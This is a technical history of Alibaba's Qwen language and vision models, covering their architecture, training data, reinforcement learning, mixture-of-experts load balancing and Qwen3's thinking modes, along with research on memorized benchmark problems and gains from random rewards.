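In the report, the team also tested Qwen as an agent. On an internal Chinese test with unfamiliar tools, the 14-billion-parameter model picked the right tool 98% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4. Qwen also made fewer false calls, 2.4% against 15%. But the team had designed the test and trained Qwen on about 2,000 examples of tool use and similar tasks. On a test built around the model-sharing site Hugging Face, GPT-4 scored 100% to Qwen's 93.5% for choosing tools and 97.4% to 87.0% for correct code. Qwen's result was still good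 for a model of its size, and tool use remained one of the team's main interests.

### Qwen-VL and Qwen2-VL: attaching an image encoder

OFA had learned language and images together in one small network. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and connected it to an image encoder already trained contrastively, as in CLIP.

The encoder divides a 448-by-448-pixel image into 1,024 squares and turns each into a vector. Passing all of these vectors to the language model would slow it down, so a single attention layer compresses them first. The layer has 256 queries, which are learned in training and don't depend on the user's text. Each query produces a weighted average of the 1,024 vectors, and the 256 averages enter the language model alongside the tokens of the question.

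The team first trained the model on captioned pictures with the language model frozen, so that the image side adapted to the language side. This protected the model's ability with text, much as freezing had protected the image encoder in Chinese-CLIP. The team then trained the whole model on captions, questions, text in pictures and marked regions. As in OFA, the model gave positions on a scale of 1,000 steps, but it wrote them as ordinary digits instead of special tokens. Bai and colleagues report the best results yet among general-purpose models of similar size in captioning, answering questions and locating objects.

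Because the image size was fixed, a long receipt had to fit the same square as a holiday photograph, and its text could become too small to read. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) removed this limit by varying the number of image tokens with the picture's size. The encoder divides the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges each group of four neighbouring squares into one token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 64 tokens, and a receipt of 448 by 1,344 becomes 768.

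Qwen2-VL also extended the rotary position method. A word has one position, but a square in a video has three: its time, its height and its distance from the left edge. The model encodes each of these in a separate part of every query and key. This lets it treat text, pictures and video in the same way. The team reports that it can answer questions about videos over 20 minutes long.

The three open-weight versions had 2, 8 and 72 billion parameters. The team tested them on documents, diagrams and mathematics problems with pictures, and presented them as agents that could operate a phone or a robot using images from a screen or camera.

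### Qwen2 and Qwen2.5: more data, similar design

From the first Qwen to Qwen2.5, the language models' training data changed more than their structure. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists the same rotary position embeddings, feed-forward design and attention biases for both. The main addition was grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several queries share one set of keys and values.

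Newer models have long passed the scores in this table. It draws on the first Qwen report and three reports from 2024: *Qwen2 Technical Report*, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* and *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues). The last row gives the best MATH score by a pretrained model in each generation, including specialized mathematics models.

| | Qwen, 2023 | Qwen2, 2024 | Qwen2.5, 2024 |
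|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Up to 3 trillion tokens | 7 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Dense models, in parameters | 1.8 to 14 billion | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.5 to 72 billion |
| Mixture of experts | None | One, open-weight | Turbo and Plus, sold as a service |
| Best MATH score (%) | 24.8, Qwen 14 billion | 61.5, Qwen2-Math 72 billion | 66.8, Qwen2.5-Math 72 billion |

The general version of Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters scored 84.2% on MMLU, 89.5% on GSM8K and 64.6% on HumanEval, up from 66.3%, 61.3% and 32.3% in the first report. These are large improvements, but the model was also five times as big, so the gains don't show how much the better data contributed. On MATH, the general version scored 51.1% and the special version scored about ten points higher.

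For Qwen2.5, the team used existing language models to filter and classify its 18 trillion training tokens. According to *Large Language Models* (2025), a physics paper that reviews Qwen2.5's training, pretraining started with passages of 4,096 tokens and then moved to passages of 32,768. In post-training, the team used more than a million worked examples, then two kinds of reinforcement learning.

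The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no reward model. It takes a good answer a and a bad answer b, and minimizes

−log σ( β [Δ(a) − Δ(b)] )

where Δ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began. If both have risen equally, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Making the good answer more probable relative to the bad one lowers it. The second kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several new answers with one another and does use a reward model here.

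The team considered Qwen2.5's two commercial models, Turbo and Plus, competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Qwen2.5 became the base for models specialized for code, mathematics and long reasoning.

### Qwen2.5-Math: learning from its own solutions

Good mathematical solutions are scarce and expensive to write. Yang and colleagues therefore had their models generate most of the training material, and used known answers and a reward model to select the good solutions. This works because solving a problem once is easier than solving it every time. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Training on the successful attempts makes the model succeed more often.

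The process started with the Qwen2 generation. The team collected mathematical web pages, used a small Qwen2 model to score their quality, and used the largest one to generate more questions and answers. They pretrained Qwen2-Math on the resulting 700 billion tokens. They then used the post-trained Qwen2-Math to generate more material for Qwen2.5-Math, and added Chinese texts, books and code. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on this new collection of over a trillion tokens, starting from the stronger Qwen2.5 models.

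The reward model went through a similar cycle. For the Qwen2.5 version, the team took 618,000 problems in English and Chinese and sampled six solutions to each. A solution counted as good if its final answer was right. They dropped problems with six right or six wrong solutions, which offer nothing to compare. If k of the six are right, there are k(6 − k) pairs of one right and one wrong solution, and the loss is the average over these pairs of

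−log σ( r(right) − r(wrong) )

With two right solutions, there are eight pairs. If the reward model scores the right solution in a pair 1.5 and the wrong one 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, so training corrects mistaken rankings most strongly.

Yang and colleagues wanted this model to judge the reasoning as well as the result. The labels support that only indirectly, because a solution that reaches the right number through a false step is still labeled good. Across many examples, sound reasoning and right answers should be correlated, so the scores probably still reflect the quality of the steps to some extent.

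The team used the reward model in three ways. The first was to select worked solutions for training. The team kept solutions with the right final answer, or with the most plausible answer by a weighted vote if none was known, and then chose those the reward model scored highest. This produced 2 million English and 500,000 Chinese solutions. Training on them improved the model, which then produced better samples for the next reward model. The second use was in reinforcement learning. The third came after training, when the reward model could pick the best of several answers to a user's question.

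Reinforcement learning used GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and the program turns their rewards into advantages:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If three of eight attempts are right, and each right attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt. If all eight were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The team kept only problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, leaving out those that were too hard or too easy.

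The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5-Math scored 83.6% on MATH, and 85.3% when it could run Python code. It nearly matched the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math. The new 72-billion version beat the old one by an average of 4.4 points in English and 6.1 in Chinese. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of self-improvement, since Qwen2.5-Math also had more collected data and a better starting model. With the reward model's help, the largest version solved almost all the problems in the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

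### Memorized test problems

The AMC and MATH problems had been on the internet, often with solutions, before the team collected its data. Yang and colleagues devote a section of their report to removing test problems from the training data. In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that many of these problems remained in the data.

They gave each model the first part of a problem and let it continue. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters wrote the rest of the question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 continued with a different question. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the missing 40% of a problem.

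| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion (%) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion (%) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a sample of MATH | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024, a harder competition | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are very hard to explain without memorization. The models reproduced old competition problems word for word and failed completely on problems that appeared after their release. The mathematics version did this most, probably because its extra trillion tokens came from the kinds of web pages and code collections where such problems circulate. Wu and colleagues found similar results for Qwen3 and cite a 2024 study that found signs of leaked test problems in early Qwen versions.

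Qwen2.5's scores on MATH and AMC, including the MATH scores in the table of generations above, are unreliable as measures of reasoning. The evidence doesn't establish how many points the leak added, since a model may have memorized a problem it could have solved anyway. It also doesn't show that anyone at Alibaba put the problems in the training data on purpose, and Wu and colleagues call removing such problems from web-scale data notoriously difficult. They also report strong results for Qwen2.5 on the new tests.

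### Gains from random rewards

A month earlier, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had found a stranger sign that these models were unusual. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
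| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same treatment did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and made some versions worse. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, reported the same pattern in an early account, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, but with smaller gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones, so the exact size of the gains depends on the set-up.

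Random rewards should raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, a part of GRPO that keeps training stable. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, the program ignores rewards that would raise it further but still applies penalties, so random rewards lower it on average. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.5 reaches this point at 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never pushes it down. Clipping still pushes it up when it falls below the lower limit. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to do.

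For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Random and other false rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If those two rates stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would add only about 8 points to the total score, and using code in every answer would add 11.5, so the habit can explain at most about half of the 21.4 points.

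A low starting score probably explains some of the rest. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format greatly reduced the accuracy of the pretrained models, and that much of the apparent gain from training only returned Qwen2.5-Math to its score without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the first group, reports that adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardized results, and argued that a gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves without training. Alibaba reported a score of 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math on the full MATH test, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

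Wu and colleagues argue that memorization is the main cause. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math on those with 5 and 10 steps. Exact answers were rare, so they gave partial credit for close ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and reversed rewards severely damaged the model's performance.

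This shows that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't fully separate memory from habit. Long sums differ from competition problems in kind as well as in age, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New competition problems make a better comparison. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while false and weak rewards changed the score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and +4.5. These results are consistent with memorization, but each test has only 30 problems, so ten points is a difference of three problems.

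Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. One of the researchers works at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, but the paper was not a reply from the Qwen team. They calculated an upper limit for the effect of clipping and concluded that it is too weak to guide learning. Clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them better. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, and argue that leaked problems can't be the whole cause. The Llama result is the stronger evidence for this, because QwQ is another Qwen model.

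A newer experiment, reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), supports them. It trained models on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, the score of a version of OLMo 2 on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different with the random tokens alone. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern. The training included none of the test problems, and the effect was not limited to Qwen, so random rewards can evidently bring out abilities that a model already has.

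*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The answer is probably a mixture. Qwen2.5-Math had memorized many MATH problems, had useful habits from pretraining, and started from an artificially low score. Almost any training that made its output more consistent would have helped with all three.

The findings affected other researchers more than Alibaba. Qwen2.5 was open, strong and available in small sizes, so it had become the standard model for research on reinforcement learning, and many researchers had tested their methods almost entirely on it. When Shao and colleagues tried two of those methods on other model families, the gains mostly disappeared. The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends testing new methods on several model families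 and including random rewards as a control.

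## Qwen3, 2025

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and the team described it the next month in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Until then, users had needed one Qwen model for quick answers and another, QwQ, for long reasoning. Qwen3 combined the two in a single model and let users limit how long it reasoned. Three months after the release, the team went back to separate models.

Lin puts the Qwen3 technical report first among the selected work on his homepage. It lists 60 core contributors, including Lin, alphabetically by given name, and more than 100 others, so it doesn't show who did which part.

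### The models and their data

The Qwen3 family had six dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, all with open weights. The names of the mixture-of-experts models give their total and active parameter counts. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Layers | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
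| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | All | 28 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | All | 28 | 32,768 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | All | 36 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | All | 36 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | All | 40 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | All | 64 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 48 | 131,072 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 94 | 131,072 |

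The dense design changed little from Qwen2.5. The main difference was that the team began rescaling every attention query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. Without this step, a few unusually large queries or keys can produce very large scores. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one token, and training can become unstable.

The team doubled Qwen3's training data to 36 trillion tokens and raised the number of languages and dialects from 29 to 119. The smallest model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20.

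Older Qwen models supplied a large part of the new text. The team used Qwen2.5-VL to extract text from a large collection of PDF-like documents and Qwen2.5 to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and programming versions generated trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. The team also labelled over 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, then trained small models on different mixtures to find out which pieces of text to use more often.

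Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba used to write some of the training data, could reproduce many competition problems word for word and may have copied some into the new data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't describe any search for test problems in the pretraining text or identify where the web pages and PDFs came from. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data.

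Pretraining had three stages:

1. In the general stage, every model trained on over 30 trillion tokens in passages of 4,096 tokens.
2. In the reasoning stage, the models trained on about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and machine-written text. The team also lowered the learning rate faster.
3. In the long-context stage, they trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in passages of 32,768. Three quarters of this material came from texts at least half that long.

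To handle these longer passages, the team made the slowest position rotations nearly a hundred times slower, as they had for Qwen2.5. Two more adjustments, applied only when the model is in use, quadrupled the length limit to 131,072 tokens.

The added languages clearly improved reading comprehension. On Belebele, a multiple-choice test in many languages, Qwen2.5-32B had scored 67.8% in Dravidian languages such as Tamil, and Qwen3-32B scored 84.0% without extended reasoning. In Austronesian languages such as Indonesian, the score rose from 70.6% to 83.7%. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 83.5% in Dravidian languages and 84.1% in Austronesian languages, so Qwen had mostly caught up with it.

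### Spreading the work across experts

The M6-10T model of 2021 had 10,240 experts per layer. Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models have 128 per layer and send each token to eight of them. This is close to the optimum of about seven that a later scaling study found.

The experts are also small. The router selects eight of the 128 for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations. Sending each token to one of 16 experts eight times as large would take the same computation but give the router only 16 choices. Having more combinations makes it easier for experts to specialise. Qwen2.5's mixture of experts had included shared experts, which process every token, but the team left them out of Qwen3.

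The team trained Qwen3's dense models and mixtures of experts on the same data, which allowed a fair test of the mixture-of-experts design that M6 never had. After pretraining, the mixture of experts Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 81.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the dense Qwen3-14B scored 81.1%. The dense model scored higher on MATH (62.0% to 59.0%) and lower on programming in several languages (61.7% to 66.5%). The two were about equal overall, though the mixture of experts used about a fifth as many parameters per token.

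The most important change was in how the team balanced the load among experts. In 2021 they had found that a balancing penalty made a model slightly worse and left it out of M6-10T. For Qwen3 they used one again, but calculated it over far more text at a time. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had tested this change in January. Lin is the last of the paper's ten authors and one of two corresponding authors, which suggests a supervising role.

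The penalty they used is

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight that the router gives it. When the load is perfectly even, L is 1.

In training, each batch of passages is split among the GPUs, so each GPU processes only a few. The usual programs calculated the penalty on each GPU separately and then averaged it. But the passages on one GPU often come from one subject. Suppose there are four experts, and one GPU has only code while another has only novels. The router sends code to experts 1 and 2 and novels to experts 3 and 4, which is a sensible division. On the first GPU, f is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If P is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the penalty is 4 × (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.6. The second GPU gives the same result, so training pushes the router to spread both code and novels over all four experts.

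Across both GPUs, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens. The penalty is then 4 × 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 1.0, and the experts can stay specialized. The GPUs only have to exchange one count per expert to calculate this. If there are too few GPUs to process the whole batch at once, the program adds up the counts over several rounds.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches on models of three sizes. The arrows in the table point from the narrow calculation to the wide one.

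| Parameters, total and active | Training tokens | Passages per calculation | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 and 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
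| 43 and 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

The gains are modest but appear at every model size. Each training step for the largest model took only 5.8% longer, mostly because some GPUs now had more work than others. Adding back a very weak local penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% with almost no loss of quality. For the smallest model, increasing the number of passages from two to eight helped more than increasing the number of experts per token from four to six.

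A wider calculation uses more tokens as well as more varied ones, so the team tested the effect of variety alone. They calculated the penalty from tokens drawn at random from the whole batch, but only as many as one GPU would hold. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 from the full batch, so the improvement came from variety. The experts also specialised more with the wide penalty. Many handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens, whereas with the narrow penalty none handled more than 15% of the mathematics or code tokens.

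The timing of the switch to the wide penalty also mattered, apparently because routing patterns form early in training. Final perplexity was 7.20 with the wide penalty throughout, 7.38 with the narrow penalty throughout, and 7.28 when the team switched from narrow to wide after a tenth of the training.

The narrow scope may also explain part of the 2021 result. The code that Yang and colleagues printed with M6-T appears to calculate the penalty separately on each GPU, from eight short samples. Dropping that penalty lowered perplexity on captions by 2.5%, from 9.97 to 9.72. In the 2025 tests, widening the penalty's scope lowered perplexity by a similar amount, 1.4% to 3%.

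But neither team ran the experiment that would settle the question. The 2021 paper has no model trained with a whole-batch penalty, and the 2025 paper has none trained without any balancing. Qiu and colleagues weakened the narrow penalty to an eighth of its strength, and perplexity improved by only about 0.01. If the narrow penalty had caused most of the harm, weakening it should have helped more. The 2021 models also trained on image-text pairs from M6's general collection, and the eight pairs on one GPU may not have shared a subject.

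The results of DeepSeek's method, which balances with a small bias instead of a penalty, also depended on how much text it took into account. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) had reported better results with this method than with the usual penalty on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues tried it on their smallest model, perplexity was 8.52 with four passages and 8.08 with 512, close to the 8.04 of the whole-batch penalty. The choice between the two methods therefore seems to matter less than how much text each one uses.

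### Four stages of post-training

The two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of post-training. The first two stages trained them to reason at length, and the last two made them more generally useful.

The first stage used worked examples in mathematics, code, logic and science. The team wanted problems that had checkable answers and required reasoning, so they used Qwen2.5-72B to discard any it could solve without reasoning step by step. QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem, and human annotators checked the problems it kept getting wrong. The team removed solutions with wrong answers, repetition, obvious guessing or a mixture of languages, and those whose reasoning did not match their conclusion. They kept this stage short because it was meant to show the model what careful reasoning looks like and leave the improvement to reinforcement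 learning.

For that second stage, the team used GRPO, which they had also used for Qwen2.5-Math and later replaced with their own GSPO. They trained on only 3,995 problems, none from the first stage, chosen to be as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. With so few problems, the training probably made the model use what it already knew more reliably, rather than teaching it much new mathematics.

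In the third stage, the team trained the model on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. The model itself produced the reasoning examples, so that this stage wouldn't undo its earlier training. The answers without reasoning covered programming, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-play and other tasks.

The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools. The scoring method varied by task. Fixed rules checked things like format. For questions with a known answer, Qwen2.5-72B compared the model's answer with the reference. For open-ended requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the response. In tool-use training, the model worked through whole tasks over several turns and received real results from the tools.

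The table shows how Qwen3-32B's scores changed when it reasoned before answering. The last two tests are the team's own.

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Noticing false premises in a question | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
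| Using tools | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The model became much better at everyday requests and slightly worse at the hardest problems. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the trade-off.

### Two modes and a thinking budget

The model uses the same parameters in both modes, but the text it continues is different. In thinking mode, it writes its reasoning between two markers before giving the answer. In non-thinking mode, the space between the markers is empty, and the model goes straight to the answer because it learned to do so after an empty space in the third stage of training.

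Qwen3 reasons by default, and users can turn reasoning on or off by adding a short flag to their message. If a conversation contains several flags, the model should follow the latest one. It did this 88.7% of the time after the third stage of post-training and 98.9% after the fourth. Developers can also ensure that reasoning is off by inserting an empty reasoning block into the model's response.

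The thinking budget is a limit on the number of tokens between the markers. If the reasoning reaches the limit, the program stops it and inserts a sentence telling the model that time is short and it must answer from its reasoning so far. The model then writes its answer. The team never trained it on interrupted reasoning, and they report that the ability to answer from incomplete reasoning emerged once the model had learned both modes.

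Lin gave an example in a conference talk, which AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025) reproduces. A certain task needs 8,000 tokens of reasoning. If the answer takes another 500, the totals are:

| Setting | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 32,000 | 8,000, complete | 500 | 8,500 |
| Budget of 4,000 | 4,000, cut off | 500 | 4,500 |
| Non-thinking mode | 0 | 500 | 500 |

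A budget of 32,000 tokens costs no more here than one of 8,000, because the model stops when it has finished. A still smaller budget nearly halves the cost, but the answer may be wrong. Lin said the model's AIME 2024 score rose from just above 40% with a very small budget to above 80% with 32,000 tokens. He advised choosing the smallest budget that meets the need. For example, if an application requires 95% accuracy and 8,000 tokens achieve it, a higher limit brings no benefit.

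More reasoning doesn't help with every task. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in long texts, the largest model averaged 95.0% in non-thinking mode and 92.2% in thinking mode. The team guessed that the extra text interferes with a task that needs little reasoning. Qwen3 could not choose the mode by itself, so users had to know something about the task to choose well.

### How small models learn from large ones

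Running all four stages for every model would have taken a lot of compute, so the team used distillation for the other six, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). These six were Qwen3-30B-A3B and five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In the first phase, the student trained on the teacher's answers in both modes. This trained it only on text of the teacher's quality, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In the second phase, the student therefore generated the answers itself. At each token, training moved its probabilities for the next token closer to those of the teacher, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

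The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one common form it is

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives three tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, D is 0.18. It falls to zero when the two agree.

To measure the benefit, the team continued training Qwen3-8B from the end of the first phase in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems. The figures in brackets are the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

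| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time, probably because each example provides more information. The teacher model supplies a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and the steps that mattered have to be found by trial and error.

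The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. That is fair for a company that needs the large model anyway, but distillation can't replace reinforcement learning for the large model itself. The team also concluded that students can learn to solve new kinds of problem from a teacher, because distillation raised the figures in brackets and reinforcement learning didn't. The evidence for this is weak, since each competition has 30 problems and the increase is a single problem in each year.

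Lin said in his talk that Qwen3-4B with thinking on could compete with Qwen2.5-72B, the previous flagship, which is 18 times as large. This is true of reasoning, as the small model scored 73.8% on AIME 2024 and the older one 18.9%. But the small model scored lower on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the general knowledge test, with 83.7% against 86.8%, and was almost eight points behind on regional knowledge in 44 languages. A small model can learn how to reason from its teacher, but it has less room for facts. Qwen3-4B also writes far more tokens per answer to reach these scores, which offsets some of the benefit of its smaller size.

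### How Qwen3 compared in May 2025

The next table gives the team's own comparison of Qwen3-235B-A22B in thinking mode with the leading reasoning models of the time. Newer models have since overtaken all the models in it.

| Test (% correct) | Qwen3-235B-A22B | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 81.5 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 70.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 |
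| BFCL, calling software tools | 70.8 | 56.9 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.1 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| INCLUDE, regional knowledge | 78.7 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 85.1 |

Qwen3 beat DeepSeek-R1, the best-known open reasoning model, on 17 of 23 tests with about a third as many parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3 on 15 of the 23. Qwen3 was strongest in programming, tool use and mathematics, where the team used the most reinforcement learning because it could check answers automatically. It was weakest in factual knowledge. Its score for regional knowledge was the lowest of the four models compared, even though it supported 119 languages.

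The base models, before any post-training, show how much of the progress came from pretraining. The largest has a third as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but beat it on 14 of 15 tests, with regional knowledge again the exception. Qwen3-32B beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10 of 15. Some of these tests were old and widely copied, so the scores may be too high, especially in mathematics.

### The split in July

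On 21 July 2025 the team updated its largest model, and the new version could only answer directly (Willison (2025), in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*). A partner model that always reasons followed on 25 July (Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*). At the end of the month the team released a similar pair with 30 billion parameters, which the programmer Simon Willison called a reversal of the April design (Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*). Qwen (2025) dates the last pair, with 4 billion parameters, to 6 August.

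According to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, Alibaba Cloud announced on X that, after talking to users and thinking it over, it would train the two kinds of model separately to get the best quality from each.

The new models improved. Qwen claims significant gains for the direct-answer model in following instructions, logic, mathematics, programming and tool use, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* reports that it had the best score on 14 of 25 tests among models answering without reasoning. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from separating the modes, because other things changed too. Both large models could now take in 262,144 tokens without special adjustments, eight times as many as in April. The reasoning model thinks for longer, according to the description on FriendliAI's *Qwen3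 235B A22B Thinking 2507*, and the team had had three more months to work on post-training.

Lin gave a fuller account in an essay on his homepage, *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. At the start of 2025, he writes, many people in the team wanted one model with several levels of effort, which would ideally choose how much reasoning to use for each request. He still considers that the right goal. The training data made it difficult, because the two modes require different behaviour. Companies that use a model to label or rewrite thousands of documents want short, cheap answers in a fixed format. A model working on a hard problem should spend more tokens and explore several approaches. If developers mix the two kinds of example carelessly, the reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. "We did not get everything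 right," Lin writes of the attempt to merge the modes while improving the data.

He adds that many customers wanted only the fast mode, so a combined model had no obvious advantage for them, and that separate models let the team work on each problem by itself.

The scores in the May report show little of the damage that Lin describes. Qwen3-32B lost only about two points on AIME 2024 when the team added the second mode, and it gained on most other tests. But those tests measure whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning was needlessly long or the direct answers were concise, and the report has no separately trained direct-answer model for comparison. Lin's account is plausible, and as technical lead he had access to evidence from customers that the report doesn't contain, but he was also defending, in retrospect, a decision made under his leadership.

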